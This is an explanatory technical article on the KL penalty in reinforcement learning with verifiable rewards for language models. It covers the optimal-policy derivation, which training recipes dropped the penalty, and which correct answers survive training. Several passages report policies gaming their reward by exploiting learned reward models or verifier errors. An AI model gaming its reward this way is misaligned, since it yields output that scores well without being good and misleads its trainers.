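# Dropping the KL Penalty in Verifiable-Reward Training: What the Objective Then Targets and Which Correct Answers Survive

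## What does the KL penalty do in training with verifiable rewards?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model on problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes a response to a mathematics or programming problem, the program marks it right or wrong, and a training algorithm makes right responses more likely. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) names OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 as the first models trained successfully with RLVR.

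Most such problems have many correct responses. Two solutions to the same equation may take different routes, and the program gives both the same mark. Early recipes combined that mark with a KL penalty, which lowers the score as the model moves away from a fixed copy of its starting version. Many later recipes, including *Listwise Policy Optimization* (2026), drop the penalty. A few lines of algebra show how the penalty affects the mix of correct responses, at least for a policy that reaches the best possible score.

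### One round of training

Training starts from a prompt, such as Lambert's example of a request for the sum of all prime numbers below 20. The model writes out its working and puts a final number in a box. A short program, the verifier, extracts the number and gives the response a 1 if the number is 77 and a 0 otherwise. It doesn't check the working, so any working that ends in 77 gets a 1. For code, the verifier can run unit tests and give a 1 only if all of them pass.

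The model being trained is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning. Given a prompt, it defines a probability distribution over all possible responses. Its pass rate on a prompt is the probability that one sampled response earns a reward of 1.

A popular algorithm for the update is DeepSeek's Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each prompt, it samples a group of responses, scores them, and compares each score with the group's mean. If two of eight responses are correct, the mean is 0.25, so the correct responses are 0.75 above it and the wrong ones 0.25 below. GRPO divides these differences by the group's standard deviation (about 0.43 here), which gives roughly +1.73 and −0.58. It applies each response's result to every token, or word fragment, in that response, then takes a gradient step that makes responses with positive values more likely and the others less likely.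 When all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, every difference is zero and the group's rewards contribute nothing to the update.

GRPO also uses clipping to limit how far the model moves on one batch. Once a token's probability has moved past a set margin in the intended direction, relative to the policy that generated the batch, the algorithm stops pushing it further. Small moves can still add up to a large one over thousands of batches, and the KL penalty acts on that total change.

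### Where the penalty came from

The penalty measures change with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Its value for a policy π and a reference π_ref is

KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ π(y) log[π(y)/π_ref(y)],

with the sum running over all responses y. The reference is the frozen model that serves as the point of comparison. It is the untrained base model in *Beyond Normalization* (2026), while Lambert describes common practice as using the instruction-tuned model or sometimes an earlier checkpoint. The divergence is zero when the two distributions agree and grows when the policy puts substantial probability on responses that the reference rarely produces. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Nobody can sum over every possible text, so implementations sample responses from the policy, compute their log-probabilities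 under both models, and average the difference. A coefficient β multiplies the result. A larger β holds the policy closer to the reference.

The KL penalty is older than RLVR. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, traces it to work on optimal control by Kappen and Todorov in the 2000s, and its use in fine-tuning language models to Ziegler and colleagues in 2019. At that time the reward came from a reward model, a second neural network trained to predict human preferences, which is only a proxy for what people want. Lambert describes how over-optimization usually goes: the reward model's score keeps climbing while the real quality of the responses peaks and then falls, because the policy has found text that scores well without being good, such as repetitions of certain rare tokens. Keeping the policy near a model that already wrote sensible text was a way to limit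 this damage.

It is unclear how much the explicit penalty helped even there. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), an analysis of the safety of such training, reports that the penalty often changes little compared with stopping training once the policy has moved a certain KL distance from its starting point. At the same distance, training with the penalty gave a higher proxy reward than stopping early, but no gain in true reward.

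A verifier is a much better reward than a learned preference model, though it too can pass a bad response. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) shows that the KL penalty, by keeping the policy close to the reference, limits how much the probability of exploiting the verifier can change. But the penalty is computed only from the policy's and the reference's probabilities, so it does not depend on which responses are truly correct. From here on, "correct" means that the verifier gives a 1.

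### The optimum

For a single prompt, let v(y) be the verifier's mark on response y. Training with the penalty then aims to maximize

J(π) = E[v(y)] − β KL(π‖π_ref),

where E is the average over responses from π. With marks of 0 and 1, that average is just the pass rate. β works as an exchange rate: at β = 0.1, one nat of divergence costs as much as ten percentage points of pass rate.

Both Lambert and Dymetman derive the best policy by rewriting J as a single divergence. Take out a factor of −β and put both terms under one sum:

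J(π) = −β Σ π(y) [log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) − v(y)/β].

Since v(y)/β is the logarithm of exp(v(y)/β), it can move inside the other logarithm:

J(π) = −β Σ π(y) log[π(y) / (π_ref(y) exp(v(y)/β))].

This is nearly a KL divergence. The quantity in the denominator does not sum to one over all responses, so let Z be its sum and define

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(v(y)/β) / Z.

Substituting π* gives

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π‖π*).

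The first term does not depend on the policy. The divergence in the second is never negative and is zero only when π = π*. So π* is the unique optimum, and maximizing J over any restricted set of policies means finding the policy in that set closest to π*, as measured by this direction of KL.

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak et al., 2022) interprets the same formula as a Bayesian update. The reference is the prior, the exponential of the reward acts as the likelihood, and π* is the posterior. When β is large, the evidence is weak and the posterior stays close to the prior. As β shrinks toward zero, the update approaches conditioning on the response being correct.

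### What happens to the correct responses

With a 0/1 mark, the factor exp(v(y)/β) is 1 for every wrong response and exp(1/β) for every correct one. When we divide the optimum's probability for one correct response by its probability for another, exp(1/β) and Z cancel, leaving the ratio of their probabilities under the reference. The optimum therefore keeps the reference's relative weights of correct responses (the ratios between their probabilities) at every β above zero.

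Suppose a prompt has three correct solutions, A, B and C, to which the reference assigns probabilities of 0.10, 0.06 and 0.04. It assigns the remaining 0.80 to one wrong answer, so its pass rate is 20%. Later sections return to this example.

At β = 0.5 the factor is exp(2), about 7.39. Multiplying the three correct probabilities by it gives 0.739, 0.443 and 0.296, and the wrong answer stays at 0.80. The total is Z = 2.278, and dividing by it gives the second row below. At β = 0.1 the factor is exp(10), about 22,000, and the wrong answer's probability falls almost to zero.

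| Policy | A | B | C | Wrong | Pass rate | KL from reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.100 | 0.060 | 0.040 | 0.800 | 20% | 0 |
| Optimum at β = 0.5 | 0.324 | 0.195 | 0.130 | 0.351 | 65% | 0.47 |
| Optimum at β = 0.1 | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 0.0002 | 99.98% | 1.61 |
| Reference restricted to correct answers | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 0 | 100% | 1.61 |
| Equal thirds | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0 | 100% | 1.68 |
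| Everything on A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 2.30 |

In the first four rows, A is 1.67 times as likely as B and 2.5 times as likely as C. Changing β moves probability between the wrong answer and the correct answers, but does not change how likely the correct answers are relative to each other.

Keeping the weights also preserves any imbalance in the reference. If the reference generates a correct solution a thousand times less often than A, that solution is still a thousand times rarer than A at the optimum. The penalty can preserve existing variety, but no term in the formula adds any.

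*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville, 2026) makes the same cancellation argument and tests it on a toy problem, which divides 100 possible actions into quarters and rewards the first and third equally. GRPO ended up covering both rewarded quarters at every penalty weight β above zero. This agrees with the algebra, but the experiment only tests coverage, and choosing among 100 actions is simpler than a language model's choice among long texts.

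The cancellation depends on equal rewards. If a length bonus gave C a reward of 1 and A only 0.9, then at β = 0.1 the difference would divide A's probability relative to C's by e, about 2.72. A would go from 2.5 times as likely as C to slightly less likely. GRPO's division by the standard deviation preserves the cancellation because it changes the weight of the reward relative to the penalty equally for every correct response to a given prompt.

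### How β sets the pass rate

The formula is simplest in terms of odds. At the optimum, the odds of a correct response are the reference's odds times exp(1/β). In the example, the reference's odds are 0.20/0.80 = 0.25. At β = 0.5, they become 0.25 × 7.39 = 1.85, a pass rate of 65%.

The same β therefore has different effects on different prompts. On a problem that the reference solves once in a thousand attempts, the optimum has a pass rate of 0.7% at β = 0.5 and about 96% at β = 0.1. Dymetman also calculates the β needed for a pass rate of 90%. The required β is about 0.23 if the reference starts at 10%, and 0.45 if it starts at 50%. If the reference starts at 90%, no finite β works, because it already has that pass rate. He argues that it would be clearer to set a target pass rate and compute β from it. This requires estimating the reference's pass rate, for instance by running the verifier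 on a batch of its responses.

The best attainable score also has a closed form. *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* (2025) gives it as β times the logarithm of the average of exp(v(y)/β) over responses from the reference, which is the β log Z of the derivation. In the example it is 0.41 at β = 0.5. A policy with a perfect pass rate and the 50/30/20 split scores 1 − 0.5 × 1.61, about 0.195, which is slightly less than the reference's 0.20. At that β, raising the pass rate above 65% adds more penalty than reward, so the optimum stops there.

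### The conditioned reference

As β goes to zero, the wrong answer's share vanishes and the optimum tends to 50% A, 30% B and 20% C, the fourth row of the table. This limit is the conditioned reference, which is the reference restricted to correct responses and rescaled to sum to one. Dymetman calls it the filtered model. One could sample from it without training by drawing responses from the reference and discarding every one the verifier rejects.

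Of all the policies with a perfect pass rate, the conditioned reference lies closest to the reference. The proof is short. Let P be the reference's pass rate and π_c the conditioned reference. On correct responses π_ref(y) equals P × π_c(y), so for any policy q that produces only correct responses,

KL(q‖π_ref) = KL(q‖π_c) + log(1/P).

The KL divergence for every such policy includes log(1/P), which is 1.61 nats in the example, where P is 0.20. The other term measures how far the policy departs from the reference's relative weights on the correct answers, and it is zero only for π_c. Putting all the probability on A adds log 2, or 0.69 nats, for a total of 2.30. Giving each of the three correct answers a probability of one third adds only 0.07.

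The unavoidable part of the KL divergence from the reference, for a policy that always succeeds, depends only on how often the reference already succeeds. It is 0.11 nats for a prompt with a 90% pass rate and 6.9 nats for one at 0.1%. Most of it accumulates as the pass rate approaches 100%. In the example, going from 20% to 65% adds 0.47 nats, and going from 65% to 100% adds another 1.14.

At any β above zero, the optimum π* leaves some probability on wrong answers, while the conditioned reference π_c puts none there. KL(π*‖π_c) is therefore infinite, however small that probability is. Dymetman proves that the divergence in the other direction, KL(π_c‖π*), does shrink to zero as β approaches zero. A developer also can't replace π* with π_c in the usual training objective, because a language model gives every possible text at least a little probability, so the divergence would again be infinite.

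This analysis describes the optimum over all possible distributions, which real training may not reach. One reason is that the incentive to reach it can be very small. Between two policies that are always correct, J differs only by β times the difference in their KL divergence from the reference. The 50/30/20 policy scores 0.69β higher than the one that always answers A, which is 0.069 at β = 0.1 but only 0.0007 at β = 0.001, as much as J would gain from raising the pass rate by 0.07 of a percentage point.

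## Which training recipes removed or shrank the penalty, and why?

DeepSeek set the KL coefficient β to 0.04 when it introduced GRPO and to 0.001 when it trained R1 a year later. Two months after R1 appeared, three groups published recipes with no KL penalty, and by the end of 2025 the Olmo 3 paper called its removal common practice. Most of these reports give their reasons in a sentence or two, and few include an experiment that tests them.

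### From 0.04 to 0.001

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO on an instruction-tuned 7-billion-parameter model. Responses were short, at most 1,024 tokens. The reward came from a learned reward model, so the KL penalty served its original purpose of limiting over-optimization.

GRPO changed where the penalty enters. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the older algorithm that GRPO simplifies, subtracts each token's share of the KL divergence from that token's reward. GRPO adds the divergence directly to the loss that training minimizes. Lambert notes that other variants exist.

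*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains why the penalty's placement matters for long responses. PPO credits each token with the rewards that come after it, so a penalty inside the reward accumulates over the response. Suppose the policy and the reference differ by 0.01 nats per token on average. A 500-token response then loses 5β in reward and a 10,000-token response loses 100β, which gives shorter responses an advantage unrelated to correctness. GRPO puts the penalty in the loss, where its effect on each token's update depends only on the divergence at that token, so this advantage disappears.

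DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, the first of the R1 models, directly from a base model, using fixed rules to reward accuracy and format. The run lasted 10,400 steps and allowed responses of up to 65,536 tokens. DeepSeek lowered the KL coefficient β to 0.001 and replaced the reference with the current policy every 400 steps. It used both settings again in the first reinforcement learning stage of R1 itself. DeepSeek says that a policy can move far from its first reference over thousands of steps, and that updating the reference balances exploration against stability. The reference changed about 25 times, so the penalty held R1-Zero near a recent version of itself rather than near the base model. *DeepSeekMath* had already tried an iterative variant that reset the reference each time it retrained the reward model.

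With a fixed reference and a 0/1 reward, the optimum is almost the same at β = 0.04 and β = 0.001. At 0.04 the factor exp(1/β) is about 72 billion, so even a problem that the reference solves once in a million attempts would end with a pass rate above 99.99%. The optimum is then practically the conditioned reference, and at 0.001 it is closer still. But the incentive to keep the reference's relative weights is proportional to β, so it is 40 times smaller at 0.001. GRPO further weakens the penalty relative to the reward, because dividing by the standard deviation of 0/1 rewards at least doubles the reward term and leaves the penalty unchanged.

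### Zero

*Open-Reasoner-Zero* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, March 2025) trained Qwen2.5 base models of up to 32 billion parameters using PPO, a 0/1 reward and no KL term in either the reward or the loss. The largest model scored 48.1% on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition. DeepSeek's R1-Zero recipe had reached 47.0% from the same base model, but used ten times as many training steps. The result shows that a model can reach this accuracy without a KL penalty. Because the two recipes differ in many other ways, it does not show that dropping the penalty is why training took fewer steps.

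*DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, appeared the same month. It argued that a model learning to write long reasoning can move far from its starting point anyway, so restricting that movement is unnecessary. A few days later, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, presented a modified GRPO called Dr. GRPO and assumed β = 0 throughout. They argued that the penalty exists to keep a policy where its learned reward model is accurate, and that a rule-based verifier removes this concern. They added that dropping the penalty saves memory and computation and, citing Hu and colleagues, that it may improve performance.

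Mistral's first reasoning model dropped the penalty in June. *Magistral* (2025) reports that under GRPO the policy diverges substantially with or without a penalty, so keeping a reference copy did not justify the compute. *LORE* (2025), which describes a model that judges the relevance of search results, gives a different reason. Supervised fine-tuning had already fixed the model's reasoning pattern and output format, and its developers thought a penalty after that would restrict exploration too much.

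The Allen Institute for AI also removed the term in *Olmo 3* (2025), to allow less restricted updates, and reported that this led to neither over-optimization nor unstable training. By 2026 some recipes set the coefficient to zero with little comment. *DeepTool* (2026), which trains models to use tools while they reason, includes the penalty in its objective but sets the coefficient to 0.0. It credits clipping with preventing excessive deviation from the reference. But clipping acts only within a batch, and the objective given in *DeepTool*, which assumes one update per batch, also omits clipping.

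### DeepSeek kept it and changed the estimator

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) keeps a KL term in its GRPO objective, but finds that the best strength varies by domain and that in mathematics a weak penalty, or none, can improve performance. It also identifies a fault in how earlier versions of GRPO estimated the KL divergence.

The original estimate is r − log r − 1, where r is π_ref/π, the reference's probability of a sampled token divided by the policy's. Its average over tokens from the policy is the correct divergence, but training uses its gradient, which is (1 − r)∇log π. If the reference gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the policy gives it 0.005, then r = 100. The policy rarely samples that token, but when it does, the update raises the token's probability with a weight of 99. According to *DeepSeek-V3.2*, the noise from such updates accumulates, degrades the samples and makes training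 unstable.

The correction multiplies the estimate by the ratio between the current policy and the policy that generated the batch. When the two policies are the same, the ratio is 1 and the estimate's value doesn't change. But the ratio also has a gradient, so by the product rule the total gradient becomes log(π/π_ref)∇log π. In the example, the weight falls from 99 to 4.6.

The old gradient also differs on average, because over many samples from the policy it equals the gradient of KL(π_ref‖π) rather than that of the objective's KL(π‖π_ref). For a single choice among whole responses, correct responses still keep the reference's ratios, since maximizing E[v] − β KL(π_ref‖π) gives π(y) = β π_ref(y)/(λ − v(y)), where λ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. But a language model chooses token by token, and there the two directions can lead to different policies.

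*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a larger change. DeepSeek first trained specialist models with GRPO, using settings close to those of its earlier work. It then replaced the stage that had mixed several kinds of reinforcement learning with one that trains a single final model to imitate the specialists. The final model writes its own responses, and the entire training objective is to minimize a weighted sum of its KL divergences from more than ten specialists. With only one specialist, the minimum would be an exact copy, including that specialist's relative probabilities for different correct answers. The specialists' training therefore largely decides which correct answers survive.

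Closed laboratories do not publish their KL coefficients. *DAPO* cites OpenAI's o1 announcement as an example of a report that conceals key training details. The table covers recipes whose developers published a report.

| Recipe | Date | β | Reference | Stated reason for the setting | Ablation alongside the reason? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeekMath* | Feb 2024 | 0.04 | Starting model; refreshed in an iterative variant | Limits over-optimization of the reward model | No |
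| *DeepSeek-R1*, R1-Zero and first stage of R1 | Jan 2025 | 0.001 | Refreshed every 400 steps | Refreshing balances exploration and stability; value of β not explained | No |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero, Hu and colleagues | Mar 2025 | 0 | None | Slows training; costs computation; adds tuning | Yes: accuracy and length |
| *DAPO* | Mar 2025 | 0 | None | Long reasoning diverges from the start anyway | No |
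| Dr. GRPO, Liu and colleagues | Mar 2025 | 0 | None | Rule-based verifier; saves memory and computation | No |
| *Magistral* | Jun 2025 | 0 | None | Policy diverges regardless; cost of the copy | No |
| *LORE* | Dec 2025 | 0 | None | Restricts exploration after fine-tuning | No |
| *Olmo 3* | Dec 2025 | 0 | None | Common practice; less restricted updates | No figures |
| *DeepSeek-V3.2* | Dec 2025 | Not stated; varies by domain | Not stated | Best strength differs by domain | No figures |
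| *DeepTool* | May 2026 | 0 | None | Not stated | No |
| *DeepSeek-V4*, specialists | Jun 2026 | Not stated | Not stated | Settings close to earlier work | No |

### Distance from the starting model

*DeepSeek-R1* and *DAPO* both observe that long training takes the policy far from its initial reference model. *DeepSeek-R1* kept the KL penalty and updated the reference model, while *DAPO* removed both, so the observation alone does not settle whether a penalty is useful.

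Two common complaints about the penalty also conflict. *Magistral* reports that the policy diverges substantially with or without it. If so, the penalty has little effect at that strength, and removing it should save compute but change little else. *LORE* says the penalty restricts exploration, which would mean its effect is substantial. Both can be true at different values of β, but neither report gives the β for its claim.

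The earlier formulas give a lower bound on how far a policy must move on a single prompt to reach a given accuracy. R1-Zero's average pass rate on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. For a prompt with exactly those starting and ending rates, the KL divergence would be at least 0.96 nats. At β = 0.04, the penalty for that divergence would be 0.04, while the expected reward would rise by 0.62. The average includes problems that the base model almost never solved, which need more movement, but still only several nats.

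Long responses can far exceed that minimum. A policy that differs from the reference by 0.1 nats per token has diverged by 1,000 nats after 10,000 tokens. At β = 0.001, the penalty would subtract a full point of reward, as much as a correct answer earns. Then even R1's small coefficient could limit training, and the argument in *DAPO* has some merit. How much depends on whether the extra movement makes the answers more accurate or mostly changes how the model writes, and *DAPO* doesn't separate these effects.

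### Rules in place of a reward model

Liu and colleagues' argument has better support. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for R1-Zero's reasoning tasks because it had seen policies exploit them during large-scale training. R1's second stage did need a preference model for general requests, but DeepSeek used that model's rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps, after finding that longer use could lead to reward hacking.

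But verifiers also make errors, and *Verifier Errors in RLVR* showed that the penalty limits the effect of those errors. The argument also covers only errors in the reward, but a policy can lose properties that the verifier never checks even while all its answers are correct.

Language mixing is the clearest case. In preliminary runs, *Magistral*'s developers often saw responses that mixed English, Chinese and Russian words, so they added a reward of 0.1 when the problem, the reasoning and the answer were all in the same language. DeepSeek saw language mixing in R1-Zero too, even though it trained that model with a small KL penalty, so the missing penalty can't be the whole explanation. For R1, it added a reward equal to the share of words in the target language and accepted a slight loss of performance. Both rewards target a specific problem that the developers had noticed. *Magistral*'s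 reward has four components (format, correctness, length and language), and none of them depends on how varied the correct solutions are, so the reward would not counteract a loss of variety.

### The cost of a second model

PPO with a learned reward uses up to four large models: the policy, a value model that predicts future reward, the reward model and the reference. GRPO removes the value model, and verifiable-reward training replaces the reward model with a program. Dropping the reference then leaves only the policy, which greatly simplifies training.

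Of these, only the programs take fewer resources to keep than the reference. The reference needs a forward pass over each response, but no gradients or optimizer memory. DeepSeek's system for R1 loaded it for this pass and then moved it to ordinary memory or disk. *Magistral* judges the resources needed to keep the reference unjustified but gives no figure. Saving resources can't have been the deciding reason for Hu and colleagues, who dropped the frozen reference but kept PPO's value model, which needs training of its own.

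*DeepSeek-V4* shows how a developer can compare a model with very large teachers during training. Its final stage loads the specialist teachers from shared storage as needed, saves their last internal activations instead of their full output distributions, and orders the training examples so that only one specialist's output layer is in a processor's memory at a time. DeepSeek built this for teachers that may each have trillions of parameters. One reference copy takes few resources by that standard, though the added load matters more to a university group with four processors.

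### What the ablations measured

Hu and colleagues ran the most direct test. They trained their 7-billion-parameter model with different combinations of a KL term in the loss and a KL term in the reward, and compared these runs with one that had neither. They measured response length during training and the average pass rate on three benchmarks (AIME 2024, MATH500 for mathematics and GPQA Diamond for science). The run without KL terms did best on both measures. They report the results as curves and don't give the coefficients or the number of repeated runs in the accompanying text, so the size and reliability of the gap are hard to judge.

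DeepSeek's argument about PPO would predict the result on length for a penalty inside the reward, but it doesn't explain why a KL term in the loss also slowed training. A second comparison, on a Llama 3.1 model fine-tuned on reasoning examples, varied the KL loss term together with a setting that controls how PPO assigns credit to tokens. The most stable run again had no KL term.

These experiments tracked accuracy, reward and length. Those curves would be identical for a policy that always solves a problem the same way and one that keeps the reference model's mix of solutions, if both had the same pass rate and average length.

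*APO* (2025) trained models that handle both images and text, with and without GRPO's original penalty. On MathVista, a test of mathematical reasoning about images, the run without the penalty scored higher at most steps. On general benchmarks, the run with the penalty scored consistently higher, and the paper attributes the difference to forgetting. The comparison probably used the older KL estimate, so the noise that *DeepSeek-V3.2* describes may explain part of the penalized run's lower MathVista scores.

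Other models kept their general abilities after training without a penalty. The 32-billion-parameter model from Hu and colleagues scored 84.9% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, against 83.3% for its base model, and *Magistral* reports that training on text alone maintained or improved image understanding and instruction following. Neither result was compared with a matching run that used the penalty. Together with *APO*, they suggest that training without the penalty risks forgetting only in some settings.

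One result goes clearly against dropping the penalty. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) trained small models from scratch, with a reward only at the end of each attempt. GRPO learned with β = 0.04 but collapsed with β = 0, its error rising as training went on. Because a model trained from scratch has no pretrained reference, the penalty measured distance from the policy that had just generated the batch. The experiment therefore shows the value of limiting movement while training reuses a batch, but provides little evidence about keeping a model near its starting point. Hu and colleagues updated the policy only once per batch, which avoids most of the problem with reuse. *DAPO* made 16 updates per batch with clipping and no penalty, so reuse does not always require a penalty.

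*DAPO* is weak evidence about the penalty, although later work often cites it. It started from a plain GRPO run that scored 30% on AIME 2024 and added five changes in turn, including a looser upper limit on clipping and the discarding of prompts whose responses were all correct or all wrong. These changes raised the score to 50%, but the reported results don't isolate the effect of the KL term. The looser clipping limit, which *Magistral* and *Olmo 3* also adopted, was a response to sampled answers becoming nearly identical in some groups. These recipes therefore relaxed both the KL penalty and the clipping limit, so their final scores don't isolate the effect of either change.

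The claim became stronger as others repeated it. *DAPO* called the restriction unnecessary. Seven months later *DARO* (2025), a paper on weighting training problems by difficulty, cited *DAPO* among its sources for calling the KL term "useless or even harmful". Liu and colleagues cited Hu and colleagues for the possible gain in performance, and *Magistral* cited all three of the March papers in describing its changes to GRPO. *Olmo 3* adds that its own training stayed stable without the penalty. But most of the comparative evidence for dropping the penalty comes from Hu and colleagues' curves, which support only the conclusion that the penalty can slow the growth of accuracy on mathematics and science questions with a rule-based reward.

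## What does the objective ask for when the penalty is zero?

With β = 0, the KL term drops out of J(π), leaving only the average mark, which is the pass rate. Its maximum is 1, and every policy that gives only correct responses reaches it. In the running example, any division of the probability among A, B and C scores 1, including the 50/30/20 split, the equal thirds and a policy that always answers C.

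Dymetman calls this a degeneracy of binary rewards. Whenever a prompt has at least two correct responses, the objective has infinitely many optima and no preferred one. The conditioned reference is one of these optima, and Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025) claim only that much in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*. In *The Illusion of Diversity*, Fu, Lin and colleagues (2026) say that the objective also permits a policy that always gives the same correct answer, but that this does not imply training ends there. Where training ends also depends on the starting point and the updates, which the next section covers.

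The tie exists because the pass rate is linear in the policy. A policy that flips a coin between "always A" and "always C" scores the average of the two, so any mixture of optimal policies is also optimal. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) points out that the KL term makes the objective strictly concave when β is above zero. A mixture of two tied optimal policies would then score higher than both, so no such tie can occur.

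Policies can also tie below the maximum. Two policies that are correct 65% of the time both score 0.65, however they divide that 65% among A, B and C. At every stage of training, therefore, the expected reward depends only on how often the policy is correct, not on which correct responses it gives.

### Zero and nearly zero

The table gives J for three policies that are always correct.

| Policy | KL from reference (nats) | J at β = 0.1 | J at β = 0.001 | J at β = 0 |
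|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditioned reference (50/30/20) | 1.61 | 0.839 | 0.99839 | 1 |
| Equal thirds | 1.68 | 0.832 | 0.99832 | 1 |
| Always C | 3.22 | 0.678 | 0.99678 | 1 |

The ranking is the same at every β above zero, but the margins shrink in proportion to β and vanish when it reaches zero. Dymetman explains this through the order of two steps. If we compare two policies first and then let β shrink, the sign of the difference between them stays the same, but if we set β to zero first, there is no difference left to compare.

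As β shrinks toward 0, the optimal policy approaches the conditioned reference, but at β = 0 every always-correct policy is optimal. Lowering β from 0.001 to 0 changes the three scores in the table by less than 0.004, but it removes the only term that distinguished the policies.

Dymetman also measures each policy's divergence from the optimum π*, and by that measure the gap does not shrink as β falls. "Always C" is 1.61 nats further from π* than the conditioned reference is, at both β = 0.1 and β = 0.001. This difference is the gap in the objective divided by β. Dividing the training objective by β would also keep the gap from shrinking, but it would multiply the reward, and the noise in it, by 1/β.

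### The size of the tie-break

At β = 0.001, the conditioned reference scores about 0.0016 higher than "always C" (0.001 × (3.22 − 1.61)). An error rate 0.2 percentage points higher would outweigh that advantage.

Dymetman's example has five possible responses, three of them correct. One policy is correct 93% of the time and keeps the reference's proportions among the correct responses. Another is correct 98% of the time but puts 88% of its probability on a single answer. By his formula, the second policy scores higher once β falls below about 0.064.

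Training would have little chance of detecting a difference of 0.0016 from the verifier's marks. At a pass rate of 50%, a single mark has a standard deviation of 0.5, so reducing the standard error of the average mark to 0.0016 takes nearly 100,000 responses to the same prompt. By comparison, the largest runs in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used 16 responses to each of 256 prompts per step for 1,000 steps, with a pool of about 50,000 prompts, which is about 80 responses per prompt on average.

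The trainer computes the KL gradient directly from the two models' log-probabilities, so it doesn't need to infer the penalty from the marks. But the penalty's push may be too small to have any effect next to the reward's, which is much larger and noisier. GRPO scales its rewards so that their mean square is 1. For a policy that always answers C, the penalty's weight is β × log(1/0.04), or 0.0032, about 300 times smaller than a typical scaled reward. The penalty pushes steadily in one direction while the noise changes sign, so the penalty would eventually outweigh the noise, but again only after something like 100,000 responses.

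The penalty could have a larger effect over whole responses, which can differ by far more than 1.61 nats. If two always-correct policies differed by 100 nats in their divergence from the reference, their objective values would differ by 0.1 at β = 0.001, though much of that difference could come from wording rather than the choice of solution.

The reward also often contributes no gradient. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, give the probability that all G responses in a group receive the same reward as p^G + (1 − p)^G, where p is the pass rate. At p = 0.99 and G = 8, this is 92%. Using recorded solve rates for 215,608 problems, they estimate that 44% of groups of eight would have identical rewards. For the prompts in those groups, a KL term in the loss is the only source of gradient, however small its coefficient β, although noise from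 other prompts still moves the shared parameters.

The placement of the penalty also matters here. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) observes that GRPO's normalization rescales a penalty inside the reward but not one added to the loss. In an all-correct group, rewards would differ only because of a penalty inside the reward. GRPO would divide those differences by their standard deviation, so β would cancel, apart from the effect of a small constant that implementations add to the denominator. Even a β of 0.001 could then produce full-sized updates. This doesn't happen in standard GRPO because the penalty is in the loss.

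One experiment suggests that β may have to be as large as 0.3 to preserve variety. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) tested values from 0.001 to 0.3, and the variety-preserving results it reports used the largest. At that value, the tie-break in the example would be 0.48.

### What GRPO, Dr. GRPO and MaxRL maximize

Most algorithms rescale the gradient of the pass rate. For a single prompt, this rescaling doesn't break the tie, at least for the average update without clipping.

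The starting point is a standard identity for the gradient of the pass rate,

∇p = E[(v(y) − b) ∇log π(y)],

which holds for any constant b. Dr. GRPO subtracts the group's mean mark and stops there. Its average update is ∇p times (G − 1)/G, a constant that the learning rate can absorb, so it ascends p itself.

GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation. In a large group this is close to √(p(1 − p)), so the average update is close to ∇p/√(p(1 − p)). The derivative of 2·arcsin(√p) is 1/√(p(1 − p)), so GRPO ascends 2·arcsin(√p), which rises from 0 at p = 0 to π at p = 1.

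MaxRL, the method in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, divides by the group's mean mark instead. In a large group that gives ∇p/p, the gradient of log p. With fewer samples it ascends a truncated version,

pass@1 + pass@2/2 + … + pass@T/T,

where pass@k is the probability that at least one of k sampled responses is correct, 1 − (1 − p)^k. T grows with the number of responses per prompt. At T = 1 the sum is the ordinary pass rate, and as T grows its gradient approaches that of log p.

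The methods differ in the weight they give to ∇p:

| Method | Function of p | Weight on ∇p | At p = 5% | At p = 20% | At p = 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dr. GRPO | p | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GRPO, large group | 2·arcsin(√p) | 1/√(p(1 − p)) | 4.6 | 2.5 | 4.6 |
| MaxRL, T = 16 | Truncated log p | (1 − (1 − p)^16)/p | 11.2 | 4.9 | 1.05 |
| Limit of MaxRL | log p | 1/p | 20 | 5 | 1.05 |

MaxRL learns much faster from a hard prompt than Dr. GRPO does, and GRPO gives extra weight to prompts that are very hard or very easy. But the weight depends only on p, and all four functions increase with p, so for one prompt they have the same optima, the always-correct policies. Davis and Recht (2025) prove a version of this for groups of any size in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* Small groups change the shape of the curve, but the weight still depends only on p. Bay and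 Yearick calculate that at p = 5% and eight responses, GRPO's average update is only 54% of the large-group value.

Discarding unanimous groups, as *DAPO* does, doesn't help either. *Prompts Live on an Arc* (2026) shows that removing them after sampling only rescales GRPO's objective.

MaxRL maximizes the likelihood of being correct, so always answering C is an optimum because C is certain to be correct. The name "maximum likelihood" could suggest that MaxRL instead fits a distribution over correct answers. Maximum likelihood training on a dataset containing A, B and C in the proportions 50/30/20 would do that, with a unique optimum at those proportions. Davis and Recht make the related point that with several correct answers, log p no longer has a natural reading as a maximum-likelihood estimate.

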